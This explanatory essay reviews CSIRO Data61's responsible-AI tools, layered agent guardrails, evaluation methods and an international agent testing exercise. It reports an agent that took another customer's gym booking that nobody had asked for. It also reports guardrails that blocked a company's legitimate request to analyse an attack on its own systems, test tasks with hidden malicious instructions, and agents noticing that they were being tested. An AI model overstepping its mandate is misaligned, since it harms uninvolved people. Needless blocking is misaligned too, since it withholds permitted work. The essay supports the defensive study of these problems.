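The best-documented outside use is in finance. With Alphinity, an Australian investment manager, the team developed the ESG-AI framework, which helps investors consider AI when they assess a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. An investor first assesses how much the company's uses of AI matter to people and the environment, then how the company governs them. The framework also has 42 questions with sample metrics for a more detailed assessment. Lee and colleagues present it as a case study of the Question Bank and report that the work involved 28 companies.

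This is a promising route, because a large shareholder can press a company's board in ways a software team can't. But an investor mostly sees what the company chooses to disclose. The 28 companies also helped shape the framework, so they can't serve as an independent test of it. Testing it independently would mean following companies after investors had assessed them and checking whether their AI caused fewer problems than that of similar companies.

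The team's influence on government is harder to establish. In NSW, the clearest evidence is of the state influencing the team. The state's AI Assurance Framework was one of the five sources for the first Question Bank, so a question that appears in both may well have come from the state. Agencies developing AI had to use the framework, so any of the team's questions that were added to it would have reached many projects. The state now calls it the AI Assessment Framework, and the NSW Government's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) bases its advice about staff responsibilities on ISO/IEC standards.

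Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for assuring their own use of AI in June 2024. The framework is organised around the same eight principles as the Question Bank, but this is weak evidence that one was based on the other, because the principles in both come from the federal government's 2019 list.

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard followed in September 2024. Its ten "guardrails" were practices for organisations, such as managing risks, keeping records and giving people a way to challenge decisions. The National AI Centre, which worked on the standard, had been part of CSIRO until that July, so the team was well placed to contribute. However, the practices are common in international standards, and readers can't tell from their content who contributed what. The *Guidance for AI Adoption* replaced the standard in October 2025.

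Even where an organisation has clearly adopted one of the tools, adoption shows only that somebody found it useful or convenient. An organisation may also adopt a framework because regulators or investors like to see one. The patterns and metrics come from what people recommend, and the questions come from other frameworks. If everyone recommended ethics training, it would become a pattern in a literature review even if it made little difference.

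The team's own evaluations don't settle this, because none of them compares harm with and without the tools. The two trials of the first Question Bank tested whether people could use it. CSIRO also lists a paper in which the team applied the patterns to chatbots for financial services, matching them to the risks at each stage of development. In their 2023 papers, Lu and colleagues still planned to validate the catalogue in industrial projects, and Xia and colleagues described user testing of the metrics as ongoing. For the 2026 Question Bank, Lee and colleagues report two case studies of how it helps identify risks, set priorities and align with policy.

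It would be unfair to demand that comparison for every pattern, because serious failures may be rare in any single organisation, and a company that adopts the Question Bank probably differs from its competitors in other ways too. But a smaller experiment would be practical. Researchers could give several development teams the same system with known faults, have half use the Question Bank and half their usual review, and count the faults each group finds and fixes. They could include faults outside the model, such as a broken data feed or an appeal form that nobody reads, where the Data61 team's approach should have its biggest advantage.

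## Designing, guarding and evaluating AI agents

In 2023 the team turned to software that runs on foundation models. These are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A company that pays to use one can still change the rest of its product, so the team's system-level approach suited such products. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (2023) set out seven design decisions for them. Within months the team moved on to agents, which plan and act with little supervision. Lu gave her 2026 ICSE keynote on "AIware-centric" systems, where AIware means software powered by AI.

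Mistakes matter more once a system can act. In the article that CSIRO republished, Zhu recounts how a gym-booking AI assistant took away another customer's place in 2026, though its user had never asked it to. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, reports that the agent could not undo the change. A gym-booking agent is a useful test case for the team's designs because it needs nearly every part of them and the harm is easy to see.

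### The parts of an agent

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) drew on 57 studies and their own projects to produce the reference architecture for agents presented in *Towards Responsible Generative AI*.

In this architecture, interaction engineering identifies what the user wants. The agent can rely on what the user types, or it can also use the screen, mouse clicks and gestures to anticipate the goal. It then puts the goal into a structured prompt for the model. A typed request can leave a lot out. For example, a gym user who types "get me into Tuesday's class" doesn't specify that nobody else should lose a place.

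An agent's short-term memory holds whatever fits into the text that the model can read at once, such as the agent's instructions and the state of the current task. Its long-term memory stores past events and knowledge outside the model, and the agent has to retrieve an item before the model can use it.

The planning component breaks the goal into steps, either as a single sequence or with several options at each step, and can revise the plan after feedback. The execution engine carries out the steps, tracks their progress and calls outside tools, in this case the gym's booking service. It may also hand work to other agents or generate a new tool.

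Lu and colleagues add a set of "responsible AI plugins" around these parts. One plugin continuously assesses risk, another explains what the agent can do and why it did something, and guardrails check the inputs and outputs of the model and the tools. The black box from the Pattern Catalogue is also included, and it records every component's inputs and outputs. Registries track model versions and where outside tools come from, so the agent can refuse a tool of doubtful origin.

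Finally, the designers have to choose a model. Renting one can be cheap and gives good general performance, fine-tuning adapts a model to a specialized field, and training one in-house gives full control but is very expensive.

Lu and colleagues evaluated the architecture by matching its components to those of two existing agents. MetaGPT has several agents play different roles in a software project, and HuggingGPT uses a language model to pick other AI models for a task. The match suggests that the architecture is a reasonable vocabulary for describing agents. It is weak evidence of anything more, because Lu and colleagues had derived the architecture from existing agents and did not build a new agent with it to see whether that agent behaved better.

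### Who checks the plan

*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 patterns developed from the same literature review. Several concern how to check a plan or a decision.

With human reflection, the agent shows its plan to the user or an expert, who comments on it until satisfied. This lets them object before the agent acts. The drawbacks are the extra rounds of communication and feedback that may be vague or skewed. Another problem in the gym case is that the person who would approve the plan is the one who gains from it, and the customer who loses a place never sees it.

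In cross-reflection, a second agent or model reviews the first agent's work, which helps when the first agent can't judge that work well itself. The result depends on how good the reviewer is, and if the reviewer's advice is harmful, it may be hard to establish who is accountable.

In voting-based cooperation, several agents vote on the options. This can pool different knowledge, and a record of the votes lets people trace a decision. Liu and colleagues list two drawbacks, the extra communication and the chance that a few agents will gain most of the voting power. One of their own examples suggests a more serious drawback, which is that ten votes from copies of one model may be worth little more than one vote. In that study, humans and AI voters running on GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 chose among 24 urban projects. The humans had diverse preferences, while the AI voters tended to choose alike.

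### Guardrails in layers

The team's main safety design for agents has the same weak point. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICSA in 2025, applies an old idea from risk management to guardrails, the components that check or limit an agent while it runs. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends this approach, which it calls "defence in depth", and extends it to measures well outside the running system, such as controls on training data.

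From 32 earlier studies, Shamsujjoha and colleagues compiled 14 qualities that guardrails need. Some name what a guardrail protects, such as privacy or fairness, and others describe the guardrail itself, such as whether it can move to another agent. They also list six design choices:

- what the guardrail does (13 actions, including blocking, flagging, retrying and asking a human)
- what it applies to
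- how strict its rules are, and whether they depend on context
- whose requirements it enforces, from industry standards to one user's preferences
- which kinds of data it handles
- whether it uses fixed rules, machine learning or both

Each layer has a position along three dimensions: the quality it protects, the stage of the process (prompt, intermediate result or final result), and the artifact it checks, such as a goal, a plan, the memory or a tool. Position matters because different information is available at each point, as with the gym agent.

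| Position | Possible check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Refuse requests to interfere with other customers | A user who asks for harm | An innocent request that leads to a harmful plan |
| Plan | Compare each step with the request and the gym's rules | A step that says "cancel another customer's place" | A vague step such as "improve waiting-list position" |
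| Tool call | Allow changes only to the user's own bookings | An attempt to change anyone else's booking | Booking ten classes in order to attend one |
| Final result | Compare the outcome with the request | A booking for the wrong day | Harm to someone the result doesn't mention |

In the real case, the user's request was innocent, so checking the prompt would not have helped. Checking the tool call looks strongest because it doesn't require inferring the agent's intent.

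Shamsujjoha and colleagues say that testing the architecture in operation was outside the paper's scope. The paper therefore gives designers a good list of places to put guardrails, but it doesn't measure how much harm the layers prevent. The researchers planned to build guardrail services for a scientific agent platform next.

### When layers miss the same failures

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions independently of one another, 10 out of 10,000 harmful actions get through all three. If the layers all miss the same actions, 1,000 get through, the same number as with one layer.

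Real layers probably fall somewhere in between, even when no model is looking for a way past them. Say that 100 of the 10,000 actions are of a kind that every layer misses, and that each layer also misses 900 of the other 9,900 at random. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but the number that gets past all three is now

100 + 9,900 × (900 / 9,900)³ ≈ 107

If all three layers miss the same 1% of harmful actions, 107 in every 10,000 get through, more than ten times the 10 that would get through if the layers failed independently. Adding a fourth similar layer would cut the number to 1 if failures were independent, but only to 101 if all four layers missed the same 1%.

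False alarms also add up across layers. If each of three layers independently blocks 2% of harmless actions, together they block nearly 6%. Zhu mentions a recent incident in which guardrails blocked a company's request for help analysing an attack on its own systems.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues assume that the holes are in different places, so that one layer often covers another's gaps, but designers have to ensure this. Three guardrails that all send the same text to the same language model are likely to miss the same problems, even if they sit at different points in the diagram. A mix of techniques should work better. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for symbolic guardrails in agents that work in one domain. These are explicit rules that ordinary code enforces, such as a rule that an agent may change only its own user's bookings. Prompts can't override such a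 rule, but it covers only what somebody has managed to write down, and nobody could write a complete rule for being considerate to other gym members.

Other outside work is also cautious about layered guardrails. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes layering as standard industrial practice, but says most guardrails rely on rules of thumb, have no proof of what they cover and "rarely guarantee safety". *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering an agent's actions usually can't make up for giving it too much access, and that some controls belong in the architecture or the network. For the gym, the best fix may be for the booking service to refuse changes from anyone who doesn't own the booking, which would protect customers from every agent, including badly designed ones. This is still a system-level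 fix, but the company that makes the agent can't supply it.

### Evaluating the whole agent

A tester typically evaluates a model by giving it prompts and scoring the answers, but evaluates a system by following a whole run, including how the agent interpreted the goal, what it planned, which tools it called, what the guardrails did and what the outcome was. The gym agent's model could answer every question about booking etiquette correctly even though the agent had permission to cancel other people's places.

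*Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 practitioner tools and frameworks to see what people were evaluating.

| Finding | Academic sources (of 134) | Practitioner sources (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate mainly the model | 89 | 4 |
| Evaluate mainly the system | 29 | 8 |
| Evaluate both | 16 | 15 |
| Evaluate only before release | 125 | 12 |
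| Use only automated evaluators | 118 | 12 |
| Use the results to improve the agent | 39 | 22 |

Some of the large gap between the two columns is to be expected, since few academics run a live product that they could monitor after release. The counts also need some care, because Xia and colleagues report exactly the same splits (89, 29 and 16, then 4, 8 and 15) for a different question, whether sources score only the final outcome or also the intermediate steps. They may have classified the sources once and counted the result twice. The main search dates from June 2024, so the table describes an early stage of work on agents.

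Xia and colleagues propose evaluation-driven development as a remedy. The name echoes test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that must pass it. That works less well for agents, because several different answers may be acceptable and an agent's behaviour can change as its memory, tools or model change. In evaluation-driven development, developers base an evaluation plan on the users' goals, the relevant regulations and the initial architecture. They test the agent before release and keep evaluating it in use, with human reviewers where the stakes are high. They then use the failures to improve the prompts, tools, guardrails and tests. The gym agent's developers, for instance, would add a test in which the class is full and rerun it after every change.

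This advice is sensible for developers who make the changes themselves, but it is harder to apply when the agent adapts automatically while running, which Xia and colleagues also allow for. Each adaptation makes the earlier test results a little less relevant, and somebody has to decide when the agent has changed enough to need another full evaluation.

### AgentArcEval and the tax assistant

An architecture review can find some problems before there is a running agent to test. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, a standard review method that Rick Kazman helped to develop, for agents. Reviewers clarify the agent's goals and the rules it has to follow, decide which qualities matter most, and write a concrete scenario for each quality. They then check how the architecture would respond to each scenario and recommend changes. After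 release, they monitor the agent and update the scenarios.

The method gives guardrails much more attention than older reviews do. An agent may put together a new workflow for every request, so architects can examine the limits on its choices but not each workflow in advance.

Every scenario specifies a source, an event, the circumstances, the parts affected, the desired response and a measure. Lu and colleagues supply eleven general scenarios as a starting point, each for a different quality, such as accuracy, privacy, safety or contestability. They tried the method on Luna, an assistant that gives tax professionals recommendations that cite Australian tax law. In Luna's contestability scenario, a tax professional disagrees with a recommendation about retirement savings. The assistant logs the objection and flags it for tax experts, who must resolve every such case within 48 hours.

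The review found that Luna had no way to learn from users' corrections and no system for monitoring its own components. It removed private information only from users' prompts, although such information could also appear elsewhere. The redesign added a memory, logging across all components and guardrails throughout. To balance speed against accuracy, the reviewers decided that Luna should reuse its earlier answers to similar questions, but only after checking that the law hadn't changed.

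The scenarios set ambitious targets, such as 95% accuracy and filtering out 99% of sensitive data, but Lu and colleagues report no measurements of the redesigned system against them. Two of the nine authors worked for Luna's maker. The team also did not compare the method with an ordinary architecture review of Luna, so it is unclear how many of the gaps would have been missed without the agent-specific parts. An experienced architect would probably have noticed the missing logs without them, for example.

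### The international testing exercise

The team has also taken part in tests of running agents. In July 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes published findings from its third joint testing exercise, its first on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The exercise's main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

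For the fraud and leakage strand, the testers used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in material that the agent would read. The rest were ambiguous or risky, such as posting a file of messages that included a password. Two unnamed models acted as agents, with very few guardrails. Two other models and human annotators judged each run from start to finish.

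The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the other passed 23%. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversations, the highest rates reached about 99%, although the models and tasks were different. Not every failure reflected dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed an ambiguous task if it couldn't work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in an execution failure. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, and some agents detected that they were in a simulation.

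These results support the team's claim that good behaviour in conversation doesn't guarantee good behaviour in an agent. They don't test the team's remedy, because the testers deliberately kept guardrails to a minimum. Rerunning the same tasks with different sets of guardrails would show which layers miss the same things.

Data61's contribution is hard to separate from its partners'. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists it as one of five Australian organisations that provided technical expertise, and lists Lu among the contributors. In the fraud and leakage strand, Singapore ran the tests and led the analysis. Australia helped Japan and South Korea check Singapore's labels for the English tasks, and Australia and France proposed additional metrics.

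### AI supervisors and the AI Safety Institute

The exercise is also relevant to the direction Zhu set out in 2026. Zhu describes a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for a supervising AI that has no goals of its own and estimates the consequences of an agent's planned action. Zhu finds this promising because judging a plan is easier than foreseeing it. Few people would have predicted that a booking agent would take someone else's place, but anyone who read that step in a plan would see the problem.

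The two AI judges in the joint exercise often missed such problems. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, except in Mandarin Chinese, where they were stricter than the humans. In one task, a user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Newer models may well do better. But if two supervisors tend to err in the same direction, the second adds less protection than the simple multiplication suggests.

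In the CSIRO article, Zhu says that he and his colleagues are working with the Australian AI Safety Institute on one aspect of the problem, but he does not specify which. He says they plan to combine AI supervisors with software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. He gives no test results.

The combination addresses the shared blind spot better than several similar guardrails would. If a supervisor misjudges a cancellation, a rule about who owns the booking can still stop it, and a reversible cancellation gives the other customer time to complain. Reversibility would have been particularly useful in the gym case, since the agent couldn't restore the lost place. It won't help with actions that can't be undone, such as leaking a password.

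Zhu also suggests that organisations and countries may need to govern the supervisor themselves instead of leaving it to an overseas AI provider. A government or a large bank could perhaps do that, but a gym would more likely buy the agent and its supervisor from the same company. If both ran on the same model, they could easily miss the same mistakes.
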